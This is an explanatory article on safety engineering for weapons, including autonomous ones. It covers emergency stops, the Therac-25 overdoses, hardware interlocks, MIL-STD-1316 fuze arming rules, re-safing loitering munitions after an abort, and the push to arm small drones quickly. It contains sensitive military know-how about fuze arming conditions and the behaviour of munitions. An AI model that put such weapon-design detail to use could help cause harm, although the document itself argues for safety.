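A gun needs two stop categories. The firing circuit should lose power immediately (category 0), but the mount should brake under power before losing motor power (category 1). If a heavy mount turning at 60 degrees a second loses motor power and takes two seconds to coast evenly to rest, the barrel swings through another 60 degrees. Powered braking that stops it in a quarter of a second limits the swing to 7.5 degrees. But category 1 works only if something can still apply the brakes, so a separate timer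 should cut the motor power after perhaps half a second, whether or not the mount has stopped.

A vehicle moving at ten metres a second needs about ten metres to stop under firm braking, and it may have to steer while braking. For an aircraft, the nearest equivalent to a category 1 stop is to land and then cut the motors, which can take minutes. The aircraft's firing circuit can still have a category 0 stop.

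The 2010 handbook requires only one action to cancel a hazardous function, though that action may be pressing two buttons together. This is better for a gun than the two-step kill switch in the 2021 guide, because accidentally stopping the gun is usually easier to undo than an extra second of firing. Two steps make more sense for a switch that would make an aircraft crash.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

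The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of the hardware interlocks found on earlier models with software checks. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six known overdoses. An ordinary single treatment was about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses below are later estimates:

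| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Loss of a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; the patient died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but less than in the 1987 case | Minor disability and scarring |
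| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; death after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in a reconstruction | Death after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death in April |

The machine's X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than its electron mode did. In X-ray mode, a turntable moved a metal target and a filter into the beam, and these absorbed most of its energy. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient almost directly.

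In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a change made during that time, so it set up part of the machine for X-rays and part for electrons. A different bug caused the 1987 Yakima overdose. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter read zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the operator pressed a button at that moment.

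An older model, the Therac-20, also had the Tyler bug. At the University of Chicago, students who edited the settings in unusual ways blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, but the bug injured nobody because independent circuits kept the beam off. This is unusually good evidence for hardware interlocks, since the same bug killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked them. However, the interlocks also hid the bug, and nobody traced the blown fuses to it until after the Tyler accidents. A weapon should therefore record every time an interlock blocks a shot, and engineers should find out why.

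In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. After the Hamilton overdose, the company blamed a faulty position switch, though it could not reproduce the fault, and said its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. In September 1985 a consultant recommended a turntable sensor independent of the computer, but AECL did not fit one, and four more overdoses followed. In February 1987 it announced an independent sensor, a hardware turntable interlock and a circuit to shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner argue that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make a system safe. The added hardware could stop an overdose caused by a bug that nobody had found.

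The Department of Defense handbook describes a similar failure on an aircraft whose missile launcher engineers had converted from hardware to software control. The specification did not give the time needed to unlock the device that held the missile in place, so the programmer assumed a time, which was too short. In a test firing, the device locked again before the missile had left, and the motor burned out with the missile still attached to the aircraft. The aircraft lost height but landed safely. The software had passed its tests, which followed the same incomplete specification.

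Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up article written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A designer should therefore trace each interlock back to whatever controls it, because a relay that closes on the control program's command gives no protection against faults in that program.

### Signals too distinctive to arise by accident

A steady voltage is a poor permission signal because accidents can easily produce one. In a plane crash or a fire, damaged wires can touch and send current almost anywhere. Designers of nuclear weapons therefore placed a barrier between the power source and the firing system, and made it open only for a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce.

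In principle, the signal is a long series of two kinds of pulse in a fixed, irregular order. The barrier opens only after the whole series has arrived correctly, and one wrong pulse locks it. For example, 20 pulses allow 2²⁰ possible series, so a random one has about a one in a million chance of being right. But accidents tend to produce constant or regularly repeating signals rather than truly random ones, so the correct series should look like neither.

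The weapon's own computer should not store the series, because a software fault could then send it. The series should come from outside the weapon, when a person decides to use the weapon. It is meant to prevent accidents, so it need not be secret. Separate codes guard against unauthorised use.

The Department of Defense handbook applies a simpler version of this idea inside the computer. Software must not represent "safe" and "armed" by 0 and 1, because one flipped bit would turn one into the other. It should use patterns of at least four bits that stay distinct even if three bits flip, and neither pattern may be the exact inverse of the other. Four bits are too few to meet both conditions, because two four-bit patterns that differ in every position are inverses, and three or fewer flips can turn one pattern into the other in any other pair. Five bits are enough, for example 10100 for "safe"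 and 01010 for "armed".

On an autonomous weapon, a distinctive signal works best as the operator's permission to begin an attack phase. A gun that has to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person cannot receive a new signal from outside for each shot. The permission would have to stay in effect from shot to shot, and other interlocks would have to prevent the wrong shots during that time.

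### What interlocks cost in readiness

Commanders can reasonably object that every interlock could keep a weapon from firing when they need it. Crews share this concern and work around devices that slow them down. A therapist at one clinic reported that the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, stopped an average of 40 times on some days because of dose-rate faults. Operators could resume treatment with a single key, up to five times in a row. In Hamilton, Ontario, the operator kept pressing it because the screen showed that the patient had received no dose.

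The Department of Defense handbook describes a US Navy programme that left a file editor in a system's software so that maintenance staff could install updates. Sailors discovered the editor and used it to solve their own problems. One of their fixes overrode a safety interlock. No weapon was launched by accident, but the potential for it was very high, according to the handbook. The editor could not have overridden an interlock that existed only in hardware.

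These cases partly support the objection, because people learn to ignore an interlock that often stops work for no good reason. They do not show that weapons would be better without interlocks. If waiting to pull the pins and connect the cables until each aircraft reached the catapult had added 30 seconds for each of the Forrestal's 24 aircraft, one after another, the strike would have taken 12 minutes longer. The fire sent the ship home for repairs. These cases also can't show how often crews bypass interlocks or how much readiness they gain by doing so, since harmless shortcuts are rarely reported.

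Navies also officially bypass some interlocks with a battle short, which keeps equipment running in combat despite a detected fault. The handbook allows one if nobody can activate it by accident or without authority, and if engineers have worked out beforehand which conditions it can safely override. On a ship's gun, a battle short might reasonably override the cut-off for an overheating motor, because losing the motor is better than losing the ship, but it should not override the cutout that keeps the gun from firing into the ship's own bridge. Maintenance staff may also need to override interlocks, but a computer must not control those overrides, and the design must prevent anyone from leaving them on by mistake.

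## How a fuze keeps a warhead safe

A knock, a short circuit or a stray command could set off a missile's warhead even while the missile is locked in its launcher. The fuze is designed to prevent this with barriers that it removes in flight, a step called arming.

American fuzes have to meet MIL-STD-1316, a Department of Defense standard. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) lists Revision F, which came out on August 18, 2017, as the latest version and reports that work on Revision G has started. NATO's counterpart to MIL-STD-1316 is STANAG 4187, whose current text dates from June 2022.

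### Two safety features and two environments

*MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous version of the standard (reprinted online by Integrated Publishing), requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each of which prevents unintentional arming. Different environments must release them. The standard defines an environment as "a specific physical condition"; examples are the push of a rocket motor and the spin of an artillery shell. At least one feature must depend on a condition that the fuze senses after the munition starts to move. It must be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

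*Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) traces the rule to the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident.

*Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999), a US Navy report, gives the engineering reason for having two features. A fuze must not fail to stay safe more than once in a million opportunities, a rate too low to check by experiment. With two features, each can fail once in 1,000, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, the tester would need about three million.

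Multiplying the features' failure probabilities is valid only if the features fail independently. If they shared 5% of their failures, as in the earlier beta-factor example, the fuze's failure probability would be about fifty times its limit.

A single event can defeat two safety features that respond to the same environment. Suppose a fuze has two locks that share no parts but both open under strong acceleration. If the missile falls off a truck, one jolt might open both. The Army's Fuze Safety Review Board, which certifies fuzes before soldiers receive them, would not allow that pair, according to Janow's *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*. The board also does not accept velocity and acceleration as different environments. It makes an exception for some multi-stage rockets, in which a timed gap separates the push of one stage from the push of the next.

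Physical conditions are also harder to bypass than procedures. Soto, a Navy fuze specialist, says two teams each bypassed a safeguard before the Forrestal fire, each thinking the other safeguard would still work. A hurried deck crew can pull a pin too early, but it can't make a parked rocket accelerate for several seconds.

As an exception, the standard lets a launch signal count as an environment if it irreversibly commits the munition to complete its launch. On an autonomous weapon the control program may send that signal, so a fault in the program could satisfy one of the two conditions. The fuze would still have to sense the other condition once the munition is moving. A launch signal that somebody can still cancel does not qualify, so a designer who adds a late abort to the launch sequence may have to find another environment for the fuze.

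### From storage to a safe distance

Suppose two soldiers operate a launcher for small rockets that spin in flight to stay steady.

In storage and transport, the fuze has no power and both safety features are in place. Handlers will sometimes drop it, so Soto lists tests in which a fuze must be safe to use after a fall of 1.5 metres and safe to dispose of after a fall of 12 metres. A rocket that falls 12 metres lands at about 15 metres a second. If it stops within a centimetre, the jolt is more than 1,000 times the force of gravity, which can be far stronger than a rocket launch. But the jolt lasts only about a thousandth of a second, whereas a rocket motor keeps pushing, so the duration of the acceleration distinguishes a launch from a drop.

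The soldiers then load the rocket and enter its target. Under the standard, designers should avoid relying on conditions that the fuze may encounter before launch, so neither loading the rocket nor driving it over a rough road should release a safety feature.

When the soldiers fire, the rocket accelerates out of the launcher, and the first safety feature releases once the fuze senses that the acceleration has lasted long enough. The rocket also starts to spin, which releases the second. Fowler recommends requiring these conditions to occur in a fixed order and within a short time, so that an accident is less likely to reproduce them. If the motor fails early, the acceleration ends too soon and the rocket should land unarmed. Fowler counts this as a success for the fuze, although somebody still has to deal with the warhead on the ground.

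At this point the rocket may be only a few metres from the soldiers. One of the safety features must therefore provide an arming delay, which keeps the fuze unarmed until the rocket has had time to reach the safe separation distance. The Army's board defines this as the distance at which an exploding munition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the launch crew with a fragment. The board counts only fragments that have a 50% chance of breaking exposed skin.

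The delay must be long enough in all the conditions in which soldiers may use the weapon. Suppose the safe separation distance is 300 metres, and on a warm day the rocket averages 200 metres a second over that distance, covering it in 1.5 seconds. In severe cold the motor burns more slowly, so the rocket averages 150 metres a second and takes two seconds. A fuze with a 1.5-second delay would then arm no more than 225 metres away. The designer has to set the delay to at least two seconds, which means that on a warm day the rocket flies 400 metres or more before the fuze arms and is of little use against closer targets.

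Some weapons have to arm before they reach the safe separation distance. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, compares this with driving at 50 miles an hour, when safety authorities might recommend staying five car lengths behind the car in front, but one driver keeps 5.1 and another only three. Fowler accepts that the danger from a nearby enemy who can shoot back sometimes justifies a shorter distance. Under the Navy rules Soto describes, a programme that needs its weapon to arm early must work out the danger to its own side and ask an official to accept the risk.

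Once the delay has ended and the fuze is armed, it can set off the main charge when it detects a target or hits something. Some munitions are also designed to self-destruct if they miss.

### Why a message from the guidance computer does not count

Lalbahadur's quiz, which the Army's fuze office presented at a conference, includes a proposed first arming environment for a fuze. A signal indicates that somebody intends to launch the missile. One second later, the cable between the missile and its launcher disconnects. The missile's guidance processor then confirms that an accelerometer has measured an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds.

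This is excellent as a physical condition. Eight seconds of that acceleration would bring a missile from rest to about 785 metres a second and carry it more than three kilometres, and nothing in a depot or on a truck would produce it. Yet the proposal is not valid according to the quiz, and the reader has to explain why.

The slides list four possible answers but don't mark the correct one. The answer that best fits the published rules is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly. The other three are that the launch signal, the cable's release, or both are events rather than environments. They have some support, because Janow lists the cable's release as an event, along with the unfolding of fins and "good guidance" signals. But the board can accept an event that happens within a set time if a second environment is hard to find.

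Relying on the guidance processor is a more serious flaw. If technicians tested the processor with recorded flight data while the missile lay on a workshop bench, the processor would correctly calculate eight seconds of launch acceleration and send its confirmation to the fuze. A bug or a stuck output could send the same confirmation. A sensor inside the fuze would measure no acceleration in any of these cases.

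The board allows raw sensor data to reach the fuze through the guidance computer, provided the computer does not modify it. If the computer processes the data, it becomes safety-critical and needs certification, which Janow calls expensive and cumbersome. The board prefers separate sensors for the fuze and the guidance system.

*Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices* (Sauerlaender, 2001) makes a similar argument about hardware. Acceleration can move a mechanical lock directly. If a designer instead converts the acceleration into an electrical signal, amplifies and processes it, sends it through several wires and converts it back into movement, every conversion and transfer adds parts that can fail. Interference could also produce a signal similar enough to release the lock.

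Fowler describes a fuze with two inputs that looked independent because they represented different launch conditions. Both arrived as a plain voltage, so one stray voltage that reached both wires could make it appear that both conditions had occurred. Fowler also warns against relying on conditions that the weapon creates for itself. If a fuze treats power from the missile's battery as a sign of launch, a battery that starts by accident will give the same sign.

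Revision F takes the separation further. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presents plans for the revision that require a munition's other processes to be functionally isolated from its safety features. Where isolation is technically impossible, any software that helps release a safety feature counts as part of the fuze and has to meet the fuze standard. Lalbahadur's later summary, *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards*, also includes the requirement that control of the safety logic be dedicated and isolated. This gives the maker of an autonomous weapon a strong financial reason to keep the fuze separate from the weapon's other software. If the fuze relied on a guidance program that changed every month, each change could require a new safety review of the fuze.

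Small drones make it tempting to break this rule. Sauerlaender notes that very few usable environments occur only at launch, and Fowler points out that a fuze that arms on acceleration is no use on a munition that never exceeds 1 g. A quadcopter rises gently, so a fuze may sense much the same acceleration at take-off as it would in a lift. The flight computer tracks the drone's height and speed, so the easiest solution is to have it tell the fuze when the drone is airborne. But then one software fault could both misdirect the drone and arm its warhead.

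Designers are also under pressure to work quickly. In July 2025 the Pentagon ordered its weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones, according to slides by Ostar-Exel and Picinic. The boards can refuse a request, and the slides still describe the fuze safety requirements as mandatory for uncrewed systems. New guidance on remotely controlled fuzes is listed as optional, depending on the weapon.

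### How often a fuze may fail

The standard sets separate limits for arming and for functioning. A fuze functions when it produces an output that could set off the warhead. The figures below come from Revision E, as reprinted in Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E*. Redington's 2024 slides give the same figures and cite Revision F.

| Phase | Unintended arming | Unintended functioning |
|---|---|---|
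| Before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves its launch tube, if it has one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the start of the arming sequence, or from tube exit, to safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The first limit covers the time from the factory to launch, including years in storage. If an army bought 100,000 fuzes that just met this limit, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one would fail before launch.

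The limits on arming become looser because a fuze loses protection as it arms. No single fault may defeat the safety system before the arming sequence starts or at the moment it starts. After one safety feature has released, only the other may be left, so designers cannot avoid single-point failures completely. The standard requires them to minimize these failures and confine them to a short period at or near the end of the arming delay. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a force that fired 20,000 munitions could expect up to 20 to arm too early. Most of those should not explode, because an armed fuze still needs something to trigger it, but each counts as a safety failure.

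Revision F also defines "armed" cautiously. A fuze with a physical barrier counts as armed once the barrier would let an explosion through at least 0.5% of the time, at 95% confidence. The fuze can therefore count as armed for safety purposes long before it would work reliably.

Even a very good service record cannot confirm the strictest limit, a failure rate of one in a million. Fowler reports that the Navy put more than 175,000 safety devices of one family into service from 1957 onwards without a safety failure. Launch acceleration controlled their arming. If each device counts as one trial, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 58,000. Showing that a fuze meets the one-in-a-million limit therefore requires analysis as well as testing, and the result depends on how independent the safety features are.

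Redington says that under Army guidance, analysts doing these calculations treat software and microprocessor logic as having a failure probability close to 100%. Other protections must then keep the total within the limit even if the software has failed. This approach is useful for any stop mechanism because designers don't have to estimate how often a new program will go wrong.

The limits on failing to work are much less strict. According to Fowler, a safety device may need to arm correctly 99.5% of the time, which would allow one failure to arm in every 200 launches. That is 5,000 times the rate the Navy allows for unsafe failures before launch.

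### Rules for programmable logic

Many fuzes now use electronics to decide whether a launch is real. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), known as JOTP-051, covers everything from simple logic circuits to microcontrollers, which are small computers on a single chip. Its requirements are the same as those in the 2011 edition that Hughes explained:

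| Rule | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| Use the simplest device that can practically do the job | Ways of operating or failing that the designers did not intend or recognise |
| If all the safety features use logic, build at least two with dissimilar devices, and at least one from discrete components where practical | A common cause, such as a defect in one type of chip, that disables several features |
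| Keep the logic for each feature physically and functionally separate | A hidden electrical path, or a particle that flips a bit, bypassing more than one feature |
| Prevent reprogramming, and do not store the logic in memory that needs power to keep its contents | Altered or missing arming rules |
| Make sure that surges, dips and restarts cannot weaken a feature | A fuze that comes back from a power fault in an unsafe state |
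| Protect timing functions from single and shared failures | A fast clock that leads to early arming |
| Document every function on the device, and build exactly the approved design | Undocumented functions, and changes introduced by design tools |
| Supply the logic with its own power, as late as practical | Faults in other equipment that reach the fuze through a shared supply |

Discrete components are individual parts, such as transistors and resistors, that a designer wires together to do one job. They run no program, so a software bug cannot affect them, just as it cannot affect the steel end-stops on the sentry gun. Lalbahadur asks in a quiz whether a microcontroller may run the safety logic by itself if nobody can reprogram it. JOTP-051 implies that it may not, because locking the program does not remove a fault that was there from the start.

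Dissimilar devices do not protect against a shared mistake in the specification. If the specification sets the required acceleration too low, a microcontroller and a circuit of discrete components will both register a bump in the road as a launch. Having each safety feature sense a different launch condition helps, because the designers would have to make a similar mistake about spin for both features to fail this way.

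The timing rule forbids any single or shared failure that would make a timing function other than the arming delay arm the fuze early. It allows such failures in the arming delay only at or near the end of the delay, and Hughes says that independent timers are preferable. If one clock ran twice as fast as it should, a two-second delay would end after one second, with the rocket still close to its crew.

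An older version of the rule on memory required logic that nobody could reconfigure. The 2011 edition still prefers devices whose logic is fixed in their structure, but it also allows memory that stores data as electric charge. Charge can leak away and change the data, so the fuze must check the memory before it performs a safety function. It calculates a checksum, a number that should change if the stored data changes, and a separate device used only for this check compares it with the correct value. A 16-bit checksum, the minimum allowed, would miss about one in 65,536 random corruptions. Revision E of the main standard also requires that conditions the fuze would otherwise survive cannot erase or alter its stored program.

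Directive 3000.09 requires that programmers be able to correct an autonomous weapon's unintended behaviour quickly, but nobody may reprogram the safety logic in its fuze. Both rules can be met as long as that logic is separate from the software that programmers can update. A bad update could then send the weapon to the wrong place, but it could not change the conditions under which the warhead arms.

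JOTP-051 also warns that designers can use any logic device unsafely. A revision is in progress, and NATO has already incorporated its content into STANAG 4187.

### What a fuze cannot prevent

A fuze protects the people who store, carry and launch a weapon, but it cannot always protect them from fire, because enough heat can set off explosives even with every safety feature in place. Soto describes an accident on an American aircraft carrier in January 1969, when exhaust from an engine starter heated a pod of rockets until a warhead detonated. The explosions and fire killed 28 people and injured 344.

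The fuze may also give little protection to friendly troops farther along the flight path, because the Army measures safe separation from the launch crew. Some fuzes deal with this by sensing the launch but staying unarmed until they receive a command near the point where they should explode. Janow says this can protect troops when a weapon fires over their heads. However, the fire control system supplies the distance to that point, so an error in that system could arm the munition above the people it was meant to pass over.

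A fuze also responds to a mistaken launch as it would to a deliberate one. If faulty software fires a rocket, the rocket still accelerates, spins and moves away from its launcher, so the fuze arms.

A fuze built to MIL-STD-1316 also does not check whether the target is the right one. The standard's failure limits apply only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer need protection. According to Fowler, its safety rules normally do not cover the part of the fuze that detects the target. In the earlier example of a program that shifts every target 400 metres east, a missile's fuze would detect a real launch, wait until the crew was safe and arm correctly on the way to the wrong place. The Patriot missile that killed the Tornado's crew in 2003 had also been through a real launch and flown clear of the soldiers who fired it, so a fuze that met all these rules would still have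 armed.

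## Making a weapon safe again after an abort

An artillery shell never comes back, so its fuze only has to arm. A loitering munition might circle for 15 minutes, start its dive, turn away because a family has walked into view, and land beside the soldiers who launched it. The arming delay protected those soldiers on the way out, but a fuze that senses only the launch will still be armed when the munition comes back inside the safe separation distance.

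Disarming the warhead in flight is not enough, because it may be able to arm again within seconds. The operator wants this ability while the munition is over a target, but it is dangerous once the munition is on the ground. Re-safing has to leave the weapon safe to approach, so the warhead should not be able to arm again without a new launch.

### Mechanical and electronic fuzes

A mechanical fuze arms by moving a physical barrier out of the way. An electronic fuze arms by storing the electrical energy it needs to set off the charge. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, an undated document promoting electronic fuzes, says that a mechanical fuze, once armed, stays armed "forever", even if it is a dud, and that an electronic fuze without power is "as safe as the day it left the factory".

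At least one mechanical fuze is an exception. Rogue 1 is a small loitering munition that takes off vertically. *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Rogue 1* (ASDNews, 2024), a press release from the manufacturer, describes a "first-of-its-kind mechanical interrupt" that lets soldiers recover and reuse the aircraft after an abort. *SOF Week 2025* (Shephard, 2025) reports a company official as saying that the operator can disarm the fuze during or after the flight, and that it meets both MIL-STD-1316 and MIL-STD-1911, the American standard for explosives placed by hand. If the interrupt was the first of its kind, "forever" was a fair description of earlier mechanical fuzes.

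A barrier that can move back can stick halfway. Northrop Grumman lists sticking and breakage among the common failures of mechanical fuzes. It adds that technicians can test all the electronics in an electronic fuze but can only partly test a mechanical one without destroying components. This limit on testing matters more for a munition that flies many times, because each landing may damage a part that worked on the previous flight.

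The claim about electronic fuzes is also too strong. The explosive is still there, a crash may have damaged the fuze, and the stored energy takes time to drain after the power goes off. Revision E of MIL-STD-1316, as Integrated Publishing reprints it, required a fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of its arming life. It also required designers to protect the means of doing so against common-cause failures. Revision F was to drop the 30-minute figure, according to Lalbahadur.

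Suppose the energy stored in a fuze halves every minute, so that about a thousandth remains after ten minutes. If damage slows the drain so that the energy halves only every ten minutes, an eighth remains after half an hour. A crew that relies on waiting therefore needs a waiting time that the designer calculated for both damaged and undamaged fuzes.

The waiting time also doesn't start until the fuze loses power. If the flight computer controls that power and freezes during an approach, the fuze may stay armed until the battery runs down. The fuze therefore needs its own supply switch, wired like the sentry gun's relay so that it opens when permission stops. The rotors can then keep turning while the warhead loses its energy.

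### What tells a crew that it can approach

The Pentagon's 2021 guidance tells people to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until they verify its state. Suppose a munition has landed 40 metres from the two soldiers who launched it, and their tablet shows "disarmed". How much they should trust that status depends on its source.

| Evidence | What it confirms | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet shows that the operator sent a disarm command | Somebody pressed the button | The munition may not have received the command |
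| The flight computer reports that the warhead is disarmed | The computer ran its disarm routine | The barrier may have jammed, or the display may have frozen on an old report |
| An indicator on the munition responds directly to the barrier or the stored energy | The physical state of the fuze | The indicator may be broken, or underneath the wreck |
| The set waiting time has passed | The stored energy has drained, if the power went off and the drain works | Waiting does not move a mechanical barrier |

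Rogue 1 has a visual indicator that shows when soldiers may approach, according to the company official. Such an indicator is useful only if it measures the fuze itself. Suppose soldiers recover 10,000 munitions and re-safing fails once in 1,000 times, so ten land armed. If the indicator measures the fuze's barrier and wrongly shows "safe" for one armed munition in 100, there is about a one in ten chance that it shows any of the ten as safe. If it merely repeats the disarm command, it could show all ten as safe.

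The indicator should also be designed so that a fault never makes an armed munition look safe. A green lamp that means "safe" meets this requirement, because it goes dark if its wire breaks and people stay away. A red lamp that means "armed" would also go dark, and the munition would then look safe. The crew should be able to read the indicator with binoculars or a camera from outside the range of the warhead's fragments, so that no one has to approach a munition that may still be armed.

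Sometimes the crew can't see the indicator and has to leave the munition for a disposal team. Revision E required fuzes to have features that help these teams, even if the fuzes could also make themselves inert or destroy themselves.

### Waving off an attack

Calling off a loitering munition's attack in flight is a "wave-off". The best-known munition with this feature is the Switchblade, a tube-launched family made by AeroVironment. The datasheet for a current small model lists a "patented wave-off feature & recommit capability" (AeroVironment, 2025). *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (ASDNews, 2025), a company press release from October 2025, says that the newest models share these features. According to an earlier release, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), an operator of the larger Switchblade 600 who sees non-combatants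 near the target can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or a different one, several times if necessary.

These are a seller's descriptions, and "at any time" can't be literally true. GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* reproduces technical requirements from January 2022 for this class of missile, under which the operator must be able to redirect the missile four seconds before impact. C4ISRNET's *First, don't call them "kamikaze drones"* quotes a similar figure for the Switchblade, about four seconds before detonation.

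A car can drive close to the target in the last four seconds before impact, when the operator can no longer call off the missile. The smaller Switchblade can dash at 100 miles an hour, so it is still about 180 metres from its target when those four seconds begin. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres in that time. If it started 80 metres from the target and drove towards it, it would be within 25 metres at impact, inside the 30-metre zone in which the requirements call for the missile to minimise collateral damage.

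The requirements also specify that the missile "shall automatically disarm upon wave-off", though this is something the manufacturer must deliver, not a test result. Ideally the missile disarms before it tries to turn away, because the flight controls may be the part that has failed. A disarmed missile that still hits the target would not detonate and throw fragments over everyone nearby, but the impact can still kill someone. The Switchblade 600 missile weighs 15 kilograms and can reach 115 miles an hour, which gives it about the energy of a one-tonne car at 23 kilometres an hour.

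After an abort, a munition must be armed again before a second attack. The fuze rules call for two independent safety features released by different physical conditions, but a munition that is already circling will not go through another launch. The designer could have the fuze record that a real launch took place and let the operator's new command restore only the last arming step. This is reasonable in the air, but if the record survives the landing, a stray command or a software fault could complete the arming while a soldier is picking the munition up. The record should therefore not outlast the flight, and a restart or a change of battery should not restore it.

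The 2022 requirements say that a missile that doesn't attack should be recoverable and able to fly again, but they list this as an "objective", a goal beyond the minimum. The minimum is that the operator can destroy the missile by command. After a wave-off, the operator of a missile that meets only the minimum would have to find another target or blow the missile up somewhere empty before its battery runs out. This choice could tempt a crew to accept a doubtful target. A missile that can land removes some of that pressure, but its crew then has to approach it.

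A wave-off also needs a working radio path to the munition, which raises problems of its own.

### The new rules for remotely controlled fuzes

The officials who write fuze standards anticipated this problem more than a decade ago. Lalbahadur, who chaired the American and NATO working groups, listed a planned document on wireless munitions that could go "off/on/off", which a fuze built to arm once cannot do. Picinic (2020) listed safety criteria for remotely controlled fuzing among the standards in development.

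The resulting American document appears to be JOTP-057, which gives guidance on designing safe fuzes for remotely controlled munitions. In their August 2026 briefing, Ostar-Exel and Picinic list it as a recent accomplishment but give no publication date. It is meant to help programmes develop, test and deliver "safe and recoverable" fuzing for armed drones.

NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4809, an agreement on safety requirements for remotely controlled fuzing, with an accompanying publication, AOP-67. Ostar-Exel and Picinic expected NATO to ratify the agreement in September 2026, when the alliance's fuze group was due to meet in Stockholm. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation of the ratification.

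Neither JOTP-057 nor STANAG 4809 with AOP-67 appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check what proof they require that a returned weapon is safe, or whether they allow a fuze to retain a record of its launch. Small companies new to weapons work have the most to learn from such rules. If they can get the text only after winning a contract or joining a government partnership, some will have finalized their designs before reading it.

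### Thirty days to answer

The Department of Defense order *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (July 10, 2025) calls for every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. It gives weapons boards 30 days to answer requests to arm small drones, calls for faster, standardised "safe weaponization", and states that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". The same drive seeks more than 300,000 drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

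An army that waits years for a perfect fuze may lose soldiers whom an adequate one would have saved. This argument for speed rests on evidence from Ukraine. The Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* attributes around 70% of confirmed Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones. Shephard, citing a Teledyne FLIR white paper, reports more than 3,000 drone strikes in Ukraine in March 2025, compared with 53 in the first month of the war.

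Delays in approval can also make weapons less safe. Units in Ukraine have fitted explosives to commercial drones in workshops, often with their own arming arrangements. Reliable public figures on how often these weapons hurt the people handling them are hard to find. But soldiers who need a weapon this month and can't get an approved one will probably build one, and it is unlikely to have two independent safety features or a dependable way to return to a safe state.

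The safety boards are concerned because deaths led to these rules. Redington, an Army fuze engineer, writes that most fuze safety requirements "have been paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians". The concern is more pressing when many weapons are fielded. If 300,000 drones carried fuzes that just met the limit of one unsafe failure in a million before launch, the chance of at least one such failure would be about one in four. With a hastily designed fuze that failed once in 10,000 times, the army could expect 30 such failures.

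The 30-day deadline is less reckless than it sounds, because it applies to the board's decision, the board can refuse, and the testing is not shortened. A single safety feature needs roughly 3,000 trials, so testers would have to complete 100 a day to finish within the deadline. A board can approve a fuze in a month only if most of the evidence exists before the request arrives.

That is the best argument for a standard drone fuze. A board could examine the fuze thoroughly once, then check only its fit with each new aircraft. The Army is already working on the connection between fuze and aircraft. *Lethal unmanned aerial systems* (DiMartino, Sebasto and Kowal, 2025) describes a common specification, Picatinny CLIK, which covers the mechanical attachment, the power and messages, and the safety-critical design that links the ground station, the drone and its explosive payload. The Army is also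 developing a drone safe-and-arm device that meets MIL-STD-1316.

In a separate effort with industry, the military is working on standard fuzing with the National Armaments Consortium, a group of more than 1,200 organisations, according to DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production*. The consortium's director, Ben Harris, expects the government to guard safety "jealously" and manufacturers to object that some requirements are too hard and would slow production. He thinks the two sides will settle on a few concepts that both know to be safe. Modifying an approved system could take 12 months, and a new type of fuze would be more complicated.

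The order's goal of having soldiers assemble drones from commercial parts with "swappable payloads and software packages" is a harder problem than the deadline. A payload that fits a shared connector may still have a fuze designed for the launch conditions of a faster aircraft, which a gentle quadcopter may not produce. Some of the payloads that DiMartino and colleagues describe fly one way with the drone, while others drop from a drone that then returns. If a grenade fails to drop, the drone may bring it back to a crew that expects an empty aircraft. The ground station should therefore use a sensor at the attachment to show whether the payload has left, and the crew should treat a missing reading as a grenade still on board.

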